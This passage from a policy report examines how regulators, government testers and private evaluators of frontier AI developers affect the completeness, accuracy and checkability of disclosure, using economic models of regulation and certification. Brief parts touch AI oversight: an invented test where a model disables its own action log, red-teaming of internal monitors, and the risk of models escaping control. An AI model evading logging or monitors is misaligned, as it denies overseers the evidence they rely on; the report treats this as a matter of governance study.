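# Joint, pooled and competing oversight of frontier AI developers: effects on what the developers disclose

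## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what counts as better disclosure

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at models no more than a year behind the best, and includes both companies that train such models from scratch and those that substantially extend an existing one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Regulators, government institutes that test AI models, and private organisations given access by the companies all examine these developers, and all rely largely on information that the developers supply. It therefore matters whether a developer discloses more, and more accurately, to several overseers than to one, whether a single audit body shared by several parties would do better,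 and what happens when overseers compete for access.

### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

Outsiders can learn about a publicly sold model from customers' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' analysis. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a model used only by the company's own staff produces no such evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Internal models can also be riskier. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing the company's code or starting to train another model.

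*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could report about this internal use. The list includes the share of computing that goes to internal models, how long those models work without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it. Developers could also report their security against theft, incidents in which a model did something it should not have, and the results of safety tests. They do publish test results, but Brundage and colleagues observe that these rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

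Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that certain safety information would help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Few people who write about AI oversight want developers to publish everything, but they disagree about who should have access to the unpublished information.

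Some information is unknown even to the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention a researcher from the evaluator METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An overseer can therefore get more information either by drawing out what the company already has or by finding what it has missed, and an arrangement that suits one may not suit the other.

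### Regulators, government testers and private evaluators

A regulator has legal powers over the developer. The current example is the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to the models, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can fine providers for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for not answering, and that if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model directly, including its source code if necessary. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

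A government testing institute has technical staff and official standing, but it may lack the power to compel access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, often before release, but only with the developers' permission. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back until American authorities had finished their own tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had already called that July for a regulator that could compel access (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026).

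A private evaluator is a company or non-profit that a developer gives access under contract. METR, a non-profit, is the leading example. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. The contract also gave Anthropic a redaction right, which let it remove non-public information from what METR publishes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

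The AI Office is the only one of these three bodies that can compel a developer to answer. The British institute and METR depend on consent, which the developer can withdraw or make conditional. But an overseer with legal power does not necessarily see more than one without it. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use but, as Kwon and Casper note, not the underlying test data. METR, which has no legal power, saw much more than summaries. Kwon and Casper also note that regulators can get stuck because they must know that an internal system exists before they can demand information about it. Under a bill before the US Congress, for instance, officials could ask for code, data and the model itself, but they would have no way of knowing which companies to ask about systems used only internally.

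Oversight can also combine compulsion and consent. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. A company in such a dialogue cooperates knowing that the Commission may use those powers if it stops. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews, reports one example, in which the Office sent the two companies requests about security incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

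### One overseer, several, or one audit that several share

In the simplest arrangement, a single overseer receives and checks the developer's information, so the developer answers one set of questions. If that overseer is lax or asks the wrong questions, no other overseer is there to notice.

Large developers today are closer to having several uncoordinated overseers. Each body asks its own questions and keeps its own answers. A developer could give two of them conflicting accounts, and neither would find out unless they compared what they had been told. Where overseers depend on the developer's consent, it can also practice auditor shopping by picking the overseer it expects to be most lenient, or by letting the others know that it might. Overseers, in turn, may be tempted to free ride, putting in less effort because they presume somebody else will do the work.

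In a joint examination, several overseers examine a developer together and share the evidence. The developer gives one account to all of them at once, though each overseer keeps its existing powers and may reach a different conclusion.

A pooled audit goes further by replacing several audits with one. People use "pooling" to mean at least three different things, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

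- **Shared payment and assignment.** Companies pay into a common fund, and some body other than the company decides which auditor goes where. This cuts the tie between the auditor's income and the goodwill of the company it examines. It need not reduce the number of audits at all.
- **One audit for many clients.** An auditor examines the developer once, and customers, investors or insurers all rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues see this as a main attraction of auditing, since most businesses and government agencies cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves. The developer may still choose and pay the auditor, so the old conflict of interest can survive intact.
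- **One audit for many regulators.** Authorities in different countries, or under different laws, agree to accept the same audit. The developer saves the cost of repeating itself. If the auditor has missed something, every authority that accepted the audit has now missed it too.

A scheme can combine these. For example, a common fund could pay for one audit that ten regulators accept and a thousand customers read. If such a scheme produced better information, it would still be unclear whether the common funding or the sharing of the audit was responsible. The difference matters because a government could adopt either without the other.

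### Four measures of disclosure, and two audiences

This report compares oversight arrangements by the quality of the disclosure they produce, which has four parts. Completeness is how much of the relevant information the developer discloses. Accuracy is whether the disclosed information is true and fairly described. Timeliness is whether it arrives while it can still affect a decision. Checkability is whether the recipient can test it against something other than the developer's word.

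An invented case shows how these come apart. On 1 March a developer tests an unreleased model to see whether it will switch off the log of its own actions when the log slows it down. The model does so in 14 of 200 runs. Engineers add a warning to its instructions and repeat the test, and the figure falls to 3 in 200. The company plans to release the model on 1 April. It might report all this to an overseer in any of four ways:

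- **The partial report**, on 5 March, gives the result of 3 in 200 and encloses the logs of those runs. It leaves out the first round.
- **The false report**, also on 5 March, gives both rounds with their logs but blames the 14 failures on a fault in the test software, which the engineers had already ruled out.
- **The late report** gives both rounds, the right explanation and all the logs, on 1 June.
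- **The bare report**, on 5 March, gives both figures and the right explanation. It encloses no logs and offers no access to the model.

Each report fails on one measure, but some failures are easier to detect than others. A competent overseer could catch the false report by reading the logs and the late one by checking its date. The bare report is honest, but its reader cannot distinguish it from an invention. An overseer could check every line of the partial report and find it correct without learning that the model's good behaviour depends on a sentence in its instructions. Only someone who had heard of the first round from elsewhere, perhaps from an employee or another overseer, would know to ask about it.

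Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, so even a prompt report can soon be out of date. Accuracy can also be judged only when a claim is specific enough to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what AI companies now say about the risk of losing control of their systems is mostly too general for anyone to verify or refute. If she is right, an arrangement that only checks existing claims will score well on accuracy, but outsiders will learn little from it.

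Disclosure to overseers and disclosure to the public are separate, and one can rise while the other falls. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal, had developers report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, a list that does not include the general public. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend giving the public short or redacted summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. The developer in the invented case could send a regulator both rounds with all the logs, then cite the regulator's review while cutting its public account from a page of figures to one reassuring sentence.

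Anthropic's dealings with METR show that an evaluator can be told more than the public, though they don't show a fall in disclosure to either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that METR had a private version of a document that the public could read only with redactions. The public would probably have learned even less without METR. But Cotra points out that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell a searching investigation from a friendly one. Published evidence makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient evaluator without being noticed, so what the public learns affects how far it can trust what the overseers were told.

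### Why the arrangements are hard to compare

No published study compares what AI developers disclose under one overseer with what they disclose under several, or under a pooled audit. The comparison would be difficult for two reasons.

One problem is again partial reporting, since nobody outside the company sees what it withheld. Even deep access does not solve this. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Counting what developers do disclose is a poor substitute. If a company reports twelve incidents after a second regulator arrives, up from four, it may have become more candid or it may have had more incidents.

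The other difficulty is that developers with more overseers differ from the rest to begin with. Riskier developers tend to get more oversight. Mätzler notes, for example, that the AI Office put extra questions to providers whose models carry what European law calls systemic risk. Private evaluators work with companies that invite them, and those companies may be more open anyway. Statistical adjustment cannot do much about either bias because there are so few frontier developers.

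The available evidence addresses these obstacles piecemeal. In an economic model, the theorist specifies what the firm knows, and so can see what it withholds and work out when a second overseer would bring it to light. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions about what firms and overseers want. Experiments depend less on such assumptions. Experimenters know the truth because they set it or measured it themselves, and they can randomly assign people and firms to different arrangements. This deals with both difficulties, but the people and firms in the experiments are not AI developers.

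In other industries, researchers can look back after banks fail, companies correct their accounts or borrowers default, and check what the overseers had reported beforehand. Sometimes a rule or a fixed calendar, rather than the firm, has decided which overseer examines whom, which comes close to an experiment. This evidence is weakest when applied to AI. Accountants know how to measure a loan loss, but, as Cotra stresses, there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system.

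The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 involve the companies and the kinds of secrets that this report is about. Occasionally they also reveal part of what was withheld, as when an evaluator lists the subjects on which a developer removed its evidence. But they cannot show what the same developer would have disclosed in the same month under different overseers.

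## What economic theory predicts

Economists have long studied what happens when several bodies oversee one firm, though in the context of electric utilities, taxes and corporate bonds rather than AI. Their models differ on whether adding a second overseer reveals more information or less, and much of the difference depends on whether the overseers have powers of their own or need the firm's business. A firm has to answer every regulator that can compel it, so the main danger with regulators is that they leave work to one another or make conflicting demands. Private overseers that the firm can replace have a further reason to be lenient, because they could lose its business.

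### The case for a backup

The oldest argument for a second overseer is that it may catch what the first one misses. Landau, an American political scientist, opened a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* by describing an emergency landing he had been through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a rudder problem. He called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy. His article became a standard defence of overlap between government agencies against reformers, who tend to treat such overlap as waste.

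Adding overseers makes it less likely that a hidden fact escapes all of them, provided they search independently. If each overseer misses the fact one time in five, two will both miss it one time in 25, and three will all miss it one time in 125. But NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* points out that no amount of backup can bring the chance of failure below the chance of a single event that disables every unit at once. If one developer in ten has deleted the logs that any investigator would need, a team of ten investigators will still fail at least one time in ten.

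Overseers of AI developers could easily all miss the same problems, because they may all read the developer's own documents and run the same tests. If five regulators each received the partial report from the invented case, which leaves out the first round of tests, they would know no more than one regulator would.

Another weakness of the comparison with an airliner is that an agency, unlike a spare hydraulic pump, decides how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier writers had treated agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which a legislature or other superior chooses how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policy or level of effort, and their policy preferences may be opposed to the superior's. Duplication can help the superior when the agencies do not share her aims. It helps less if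 even one agency's preferences are close to hers, and she may not need it if she can take the task away from an agency that disappoints her. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

On this account, a legislature has much more reason to create a second AI regulator if it doubts whether the first cares about dangerous models. Judging an oversight arrangement therefore requires considering how hard a lone overseer would have worked, as well as how many overseers there are.

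### How free riding can cancel the benefit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the reasoning of someone deciding whether to help pay for a shared good. If others have paid too little, one more contribution will not make up the difference, and if they have paid enough, the good is available anyway. Two overseers face a milder version of this problem. Each one's effort makes a difference, so neither has reason to stop altogether, but each has reason to cut back.

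An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A developer is hiding one fact, and an overseer chooses p, the probability of finding it. The search costs p²/2, so each extra percentage point of probability costs more than the last. If the fact becomes known, the overseer gains b, a number between 0 and 1 in the same units as the cost. A lone overseer does best by choosing p = b, so if b is 0.4, it finds the fact 40% of the time.

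If there is a second overseer with the same costs, and both gain b whichever of them finds the fact, each overseer's search makes a difference only when the other's fails. This lowers the return on every hour of work. When both allow for this, each chooses p = b/(1+b), and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 1/(1+b)². At b = 0.4, each overseer cuts its own chance of success from 0.40 to 0.29, but their combined chance is 0.49, so the developer's fact is more likely to be found than with one overseer. At b = 0.7, each cuts its chance from 0.70 to 0.41, and their combined chance is 0.65, which is lower than one overseer's chance alone.

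Two overseers do better than one when b is below 0.618, equally well at that value, and worse above it, because a highly motivated overseer has more effort to withdraw when someone else can do the job. This fits Ting's finding that duplication adds least where an agency already shares its superior's goals.

A pooled body could avoid the problem if it counted the benefit to both overseers, 2b instead of b. With two inspectors and b = 0.4, it would find the fact with probability 0.69. The gain comes from counting both benefits, not from the number of inspectors. If the body counted only one overseer's benefit, the same two inspectors would be back at 0.49. A single inspector working for both overseers would reach 0.80, though at a cost about 60% higher than the combined cost of the two. So a national authority that audits a developer on behalf of ten others, but counts only harms in its own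 country, would search too little for the group even if it had plenty of staff.

The result also depends on who gets the credit. If each overseer cares only about its own discoveries and gets full credit for them even when the other finds the same fact, neither has a reason to reduce its effort. Two overseers would then reach 0.64 at b = 0.4 and 0.91 at b = 0.7, well above what one could reach alone. This rivalry could be useful, although overseers who want credit might also keep leads from each other. All these figures assume that the overseers search independently. If both rely on a document that omits the fact, both fail however hard they work.

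### Several regulators and one firm

Free riding can also weaken the pressure that regulators put on the firm itself. The standard model is in *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986). In economics, an "agent" is someone whose actions matter to a "principal", who tries to influence them with rewards and penalties. In common agency, several principals try to influence the same agent without coordinating.

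Bernheim and Whinston distinguish "delegated" common agency, in which several principals choose to give a task to the same agent, from "intrinsic" common agency, in which the agent's decisions affect the principals whether or not they chose the arrangement. Their examples of the intrinsic kind include a firm taxed by both state and federal governments, and agencies that pursue narrow mandates at the expense of other agencies' aims. An AI developer with regulators in Brussels and California is in a similar position. A pooled auditor working for several regulators would itself be a delegated common agent, so pooling can move the problem of serving several principals from the developer to the auditor.

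In the model, the principals see only the outcome of the agent's actions, and each promises a payment or penalty that depends on that outcome. The agent decides how to act based on the total of these promises, so each principal can offset what the others have promised and set a different total. An equilibrium exists only when no principal wants to change the total, which requires their interests to align. When they do, each of the J principals weighs only 1/J of the joint gain from more effort against the whole extra cost of inducing it.

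Suppose three regulators want a developer to keep better records of incidents. These records would be worth 3 to each regulator, or 9 in total, and getting the developer to keep them would cost 5. The regulators would do it if they acted together, but none would do it alone, because each would spend 5 to gain 3.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that a lack of coordination between principals does no harm when they could have reached the ideal result by cooperating, for example because the agent is indifferent to risk. It does harm when the agent dislikes risk and the principals can motivate it only by exposing it to some. Under further assumptions about how rewards rise with effort, the agent then works less hard than the principals would jointly want. A large developer may worry less about the risk of a fine than an individual would, which would weaken the effect, but the managers who handle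 its disclosures may be more cautious.

The regulators may also make conflicting demands. A privacy authority could press a developer to delete users' conversations quickly, while a safety regulator wants it to keep them for investigations. The developer responds to the combined pressure from both and could end up with records that suit neither.

Bernheim and Whinston also examine a remedy that resembles a pooled body. The principals each make their offers to an intermediary, and only the intermediary deals with the agent. This produces the same result as cooperation, but only if the principals can no longer deal with the agent directly. If they can, each will keep adjusting the combined offer to suit itself, regardless of any earlier payments among them. A joint examination does not meet this condition, because the regulators keep their separate powers. A pooled audit would not meet it either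 if every regulator remained free to send its own demands as well.

The model concerns hidden effort rather than hidden facts, so it bears more directly on whether a developer will look for problems than on whether it will reveal what it knows. A developer that puts little effort into testing its own monitoring, or into recording what happened when an AI model misbehaved, has less to disclose even if it answers every question honestly.

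### Splitting regulators to prevent capture

The arguments so far assume that overseers are honest, if sometimes lazy. But a regulator may learn something that the firm wants to hide and agree to keep quiet in return for a favour, such as a well-paid job later. Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can make such deals harder.

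In *Multiregulation in developing countries*, Aubert and Laffont (2000) explain that a government relies on regulators to report what a firm knows so that it can stop the firm from profiting from its secrets. The firm would rather share those profits with a regulator who stays silent. When there are two regulators, one who reports the truth makes the other's deal with the firm difficult or impossible, but does not count this as a loss. The firm must therefore pay more to strike a deal with both, and the government can take advantage of the regulators' lack of coordination when it sets their rewards.

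In a simplified case, keeping a dangerous test result secret is worth $10 million to a developer. If one regulator knows the result, the developer can spend up to $10 million on that regulator's goodwill. If two regulators know it, the developer has to satisfy both out of the same $10 million, and whatever it gives one is wasted if the other reports the result.

Aubert and Laffont note that the economists Shleifer and Vishny argue against splitting oversight among several regulators, on the grounds that separate corrupt officials will each demand too much and so make corruption worse. Aubert and Laffont reply that this argument ignores the government's ability to redesign the regulators' rewards in response. But they admit that the case for splitting usually assumes the regulators will not collude with each other, which is a major weakness. If the regulators could collude perfectly, they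 would behave as one regulator, and the benefit of splitting them would disappear.

A government can make collusion between regulators harder by giving them different information, since regulators who do not know what the others know find it harder to agree on a deal. In a joint examination, sharing all the evidence stops a developer from giving two overseers conflicting accounts, but it also removes one of the obstacles to capturing the whole group. Aubert and Laffont also warn against having regulators supervise each other, because they can easily trade favours.

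Separating overseers can also help when nobody is corrupt. Aubert and Laffont describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which investigators can be rewarded only for the decision that follows from their work, not for the evidence itself. An investigator who has found evidence for one decision then has no incentive to look for evidence against it, since finding both would lead to no decision and a smaller reward. Two investigators, each responsible for one side, will search more thoroughly. One team might look for evidence that an AI model is safe to release and another for evidence that it is not, whereas a single evaluator with both jobs might stop once it had enough for a conclusion. How far this makes up for the loss of coordination is an empirical question, as Aubert and Laffont say of their own examples.

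### When a developer has reason to volunteer information

A developer that discovers something awkward can disclose it or stay silent. Disclosure takes staff time, may bring restrictions, and creates a risk that the information will leak to rivals or criminals. If the developer stays silent, an overseer may find out and penalize it. In the simplest account, the developer discloses when the expected penalty for concealment is greater than the expected losses from disclosure, including those from leaks.

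Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, whether through a hack or a careless employee. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

This can outweigh the benefit of a better search. In the earlier illustration with b = 0.4, suppose that disclosure costs $5 million, a leak costs $100 million, and concealment costs $28 million if an overseer discovers it.

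- **One overseer.** The expected penalty for silence is $11.2 million, and disclosure costs $10 million once the leak risk is included. The developer discloses.
- **Two separate overseers.** The expected penalty rises to $13.7 million, because they are more likely to find the fact. But the leak risk has nearly doubled, disclosure now costs $14.75 million, and the developer stays silent.
- **A pooled body that keeps the document to itself.** The expected penalty is about $19.4 million and disclosure costs $10 million, so the developer discloses by a wide margin.

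The pooled body's advantage shrinks if it sends copies to its members, because each member could then leak them. If the two separate overseers could each impose the full $28 million penalty whenever either of them found the fact, the expected penalty would double to $27.4 million and the developer would disclose. Adding regulators is therefore more likely to draw out information if they can impose additional penalties than if they only receive what the developer discloses.

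The calculation assumes that the overseers' effort is fixed and that disclosure is all or nothing. A developer could instead send each overseer a summary and withhold the sensitive details, which would lower both the risk of a leak and the quality of disclosure. If an overseer depends on the developer's consent, there may be no legal penalty for withholding information. The developer then weighs the risk of a leak against the effect on its reputation and what it hopes to learn from the overseer, and it can turn away an overseer it considers careless.

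### Speaking to two audiences at once

What a developer discloses can be false. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study when an informed speaker will be honest with two listeners who want to know the same thing. "Cheap talk" means claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, each listener acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares about both listeners' actions.

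When the speaker talks to one listener in private, she can believe him only if he would want her to know the truth in both situations. If he would mislead her in either one, she learns nothing from what he says. When he talks to both listeners together, honesty requires only that, in each situation, his combined gains from telling them the truth outweigh his combined losses.

A hypothetical developer has a new model that is either highly capable or not. It wants a large customer to think the model is highly capable and a safety regulator to think it is not. The invented numbers below show how much the developer gains when each audience believes the truth instead of the falsehood.

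| Audience | Model is highly capable | Model is not |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | +3 | −1 |
| Regulator | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If the developer spoke to the customer and the regulator separately, it would tell the customer that the model was highly capable and the regulator that it was not, whatever the truth, so neither would learn anything. If it has to make one statement to both, it does best by telling the truth whether or not the model is highly capable, so both can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it profitable and its trade union to think it poor.

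A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose that a developer gains 1 from being honest with a technical evaluator, whatever the truth is, because the evaluator helps it to fix faults. The developer will then be honest in private. Now suppose that a regulator joins the meeting, and that the developer would lose 4 in its dealings with the regulator by revealing a dangerous fault. Honesty about the fault would leave the developer 3 worse off overall, so the evaluator can no longer rely on what it hears. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about treaty talks, which might turn into posturing if every statement were public.

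A statement is "public" in their model if both listeners hear it, so statements made in a closed joint examination would count. The effect of a joint examination therefore depends on the developer's incentives. It should bring more honesty when the overseers tempt the developer to lie in opposite directions, and less when the developer trusts one of them and fears the other. In the model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest with both together, but this result depends on there being only two possible situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows the speaker three possible types and finds cases in which honest communication works in private but fails in public.

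Mutual discipline also does not give the speaker a reason to speak. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If both expect a fair chance, both stay with the firm, so the boss may prefer to say nothing. The developer in the table could do the same. If the customer already assumes that the model is highly capable and the regulator assumes that it is not, silence leaves the developer better off by 1 in either situation than an honest public statement would. An overseer that can compel a specific answer is useful here, especially if it can check the answer. The European AI Office can fine a company for misleading it, so a developer's replies to the Office are not cheap talk, though a voluntary briefing may be.

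### When the developer chooses its overseer

Whether a second overseer makes errors more or less likely depends partly on whether the developer needs approval from both overseers or just one. Aubert and Laffont draw on work by Sah and Stiglitz to compare these rules for two decision makers judging a project. Suppose that each independently would wrongly pass 20% of bad projects and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If both must approve, only 4% of bad projects get through, but 19% of good ones are rejected. If either approval is enough, 99% of good projects get through, but so do 36% of bad ones.

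When two regulators have their own powers, the rule is strict because the developer must satisfy both. Auditor shopping makes the rule lenient, because a developer that needs only one of two private auditors to approve its report can try the second if the first refuses. Adding the second auditor therefore makes it easier for a bad report to pass, even if neither auditor is corrupt or lazy.

Yet economists have also shown that competition between private certifiers can increase the information that reaches the public. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) models an intermediary that finds out what a seller knows and then chooses what to tell buyers. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly intermediary does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and can still capture much of the value of the trade. Competition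 among intermediaries can lead to full disclosure.

In a simplified example, products are worth anything from $0 to $100, only the sellers know a product's value, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless. A monopoly certifier can certify practically everything and charge just under $50. Buyers will pay $50, the average value of a certified product, and even the seller of a $90 product will buy a certificate because the product would sell for nothing without one. The certifier reveals almost nothing and keeps most of what buyers pay. But if a rival offered exact grades for a small fee, the seller of the $90 product would switch, and so would others with above-average products. The average value of products with the old certificate would then fall, more sellers would leave, and exact grades would spread through the market.

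Certificates that reveal little are common. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, an American product tester whose label shows buyers that a product passed, while the exact test results typically stay confidential. It also contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives exact information on energy consumption and expected cost. A voluntary AI audit that ended in a simple pass could be accurate and still give outsiders very little information.

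Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, reach the opposite conclusion about competition. They model credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Companies that issue bonds can get several ratings and publish only the most favourable. Every agency in the model gives an unbiased estimate, but the published ratings are biased upwards because the issuers choose which ones to publish.

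Suppose an asset deserves 60 points out of 100, and each agency's rating is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. With one agency, the average rating is 60. An issuer that consults two and publishes the better rating gets 70 three times out of four, which raises the average to 65. With four agencies, the average is almost 69. If the asset were simple, so that ratings were off by only 2 points, consulting two agencies would raise the average by only 1 point, and the issuer might not bother. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore identify growing complexity as the trigger for ratings shopping. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but their incentive to shop for them could remain weak as long as the agencies mostly agreed.

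*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the ratings they like, and some investors trust ratings without question. In this model, two competing agencies leave investors and the economy as a whole worse off than a monopoly does, because issuers can shop between them. Ratings inflation is also worse in booms, when more investors are trusting and an agency runs less risk of losing its reputation. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) models the trade-off between an agency's reputation and its fees, and also finds that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when they compete than when one has the market to itself. Empirical researchers have looked for this inflation in real ratings, but the theory is enough to show that competition cannot be relied on to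 produce honest ratings.

### What makes competition help or harm

Lizzeri's results conflict with the work on credit ratings largely because the models differ in what the client can hide. In Lizzeri's model the intermediary decides what buyers will learn, whereas in Skreta and Veldkamp's the client sees the ratings first and decides which to publish. A rule that made every rating public would remove the client's advantage from collecting several. Bolton and colleagues recommend such a rule, and also recommend paying the agency before it proposes its rating, so that it keeps its fee even if the rating is unfavourable.

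What the audience knows is just as important. A reader who knew that an issuer had consulted four agencies and published only one rating could discount that rating. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* examines a market in which outsiders cannot tell which agencies the issuer approached, so they cannot make the right correction. In Lizzeri's setting, by contrast, buyers draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate. Buyers of AI models do not seem to treat the lack of an independent audit as proof of a bad product. As long as they don't, a developer with poor results loses little by staying unaudited, and competition among strict auditors will not force it to reveal those results.

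The complexity of AI risks is an argument against competing oversight. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the incentive to shop for ratings appears when competent raters disagree, and there is no settled method for measuring some of the most important risks from AI. Two honest evaluators could easily reach different conclusions about whether a model might escape its developer's control, and the developer could then publicise the more comforting one. A developer with a right to redact can make a similar selection within a single report by removing passages, although it may have good reasons to do so. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. A common fund for AI audits might prevent that collapse by making payment compulsory.

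In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, Bouvard and Levy (2013) show that the number of certifiers a client may use at one time can also reverse the effect of competition. In their model, the certifier never fails a good product but only sometimes catches a bad one. It receives its fee in advance, whatever the verdict, and cares how many sellers will apply in future. Sellers of good products want an accurate test because it makes the certificate more valuable. Sellers of bad products want a certificate that good sellers also hold, but they stop applying if the test is likely to expose them. The certifier therefore earns most with a reputation for moderate accuracy, and it has a reason to test less accurately if its reputation rises above that level.

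Bouvard and Levy quote two former executives of the rating agency Moody's on its opposing incentives. Thomas McGuire said that preserving the agency's track record was its "bread and butter". Mark Froeba described a strategy to replace a culture of getting ratings right with one that was supposed to be "business-friendly".

When a second certifier enters and each seller can use only one, good sellers go to whichever has the better reputation for accuracy. Bad sellers follow them, because a certificate that no good seller holds is worthless. The established certifier could lose the whole market by being lax, so competition makes it more accurate. But if sellers can hold both certificates, and the second is cheap enough, everyone who applies to one applies to both. The certifiers then share clients instead of competing for them, and neither wants the two tests together to deter bad sellers.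 Suppose, for illustration, that applications peak when bad products face a 50% chance of exposure. A lone certifier would aim for a test that catches half of them. Two certifiers with independent tests would each aim to catch about 29%, so together they would catch no more bad products than the lone certifier.

AI developers can work with several private evaluators at once. On this theory, proposals for licensed AI auditors that compete for developers' business would therefore work better if each developer could use only one at a time. Advance payment would also have a limited effect. Paying an evaluator before it reports stops this year's fee from depending on this year's verdict, but the evaluator may still want the developer to invite it back. It has only a handful of frontier developers to work for, whereas a bond rater has many clients. The theory doesn't fit AI perfectly, because Bouvard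 and Levy assume that everyone eventually learns whether a certified product was good, which is how a certifier earns its reputation. Outsiders may never learn that an evaluator missed a problem in a model that only the developer's staff used.

The prospects for disclosure are better when overseers compete by publishing rival reports. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study several senders who each have an interest in the outcome and decide what evidence to gather and present to a decision maker. They show that adding senders, or making their interests more opposed, does not reduce the information revealed and tends to increase it. A sender can add evidence but cannot take back what another has revealed, so if one sender omits something for its own benefit, a rival who gains from revealing it can do so.

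This requires every sender to be able to obtain and publish the relevant evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica's senders also start with no more knowledge than the decision maker, while an AI developer starts with private knowledge and controls much of the access. Two evaluators who both need the developer's permission to publish are closer to Skreta and Veldkamp's rating agencies than to these rival senders. A regulator with legal access and an independent evaluator with its own evidence would be closer to the favourable case.

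The table sets out what the models imply for AI oversight and the conditions on which each prediction depends.

| Arrangement | Predicted effect on disclosure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two regulators that search separately | They find more than one regulator would | A lone regulator would not have searched very hard, and the two have independent sources |
| Several regulators with uncoordinated penalties | The developer puts less effort into keeping records and finding its own faults | The regulators see only outcomes, and the developer dislikes risk |
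| Monitoring split between regulators | The developer finds it harder to buy silence | The regulators do not collude with each other |
| Many recipients of the same secret | The developer volunteers less | Penalties do not grow enough to offset the extra leak risk |
| Joint examination | More honesty if the overseers tempt the developer to lie in opposite directions; less if it trusts one and fears another | The overseers cannot easily verify its claims |
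| Pooled audit by a body with legal powers | A fuller search and fewer leaks | The body counts the benefit to every member, keeps the evidence close and replaces separate examinations |
| One private certifier with no rivals | Little beyond a pass or fail | The certifier maximises its profit, and buyers distrust anyone without a certificate |
| Competing evaluators, one per developer | More accurate findings | Outsiders can judge the evaluators' accuracy |
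| Competing evaluators, several per developer | Flattering or less accurate findings | The developer can hide verdicts it dislikes, or the evaluators share the same clients and want to keep them |
| Overseers that publish rival reports | At least as much information as one report would give | Each can gather and publish evidence without the developer's permission |

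## Controlled experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

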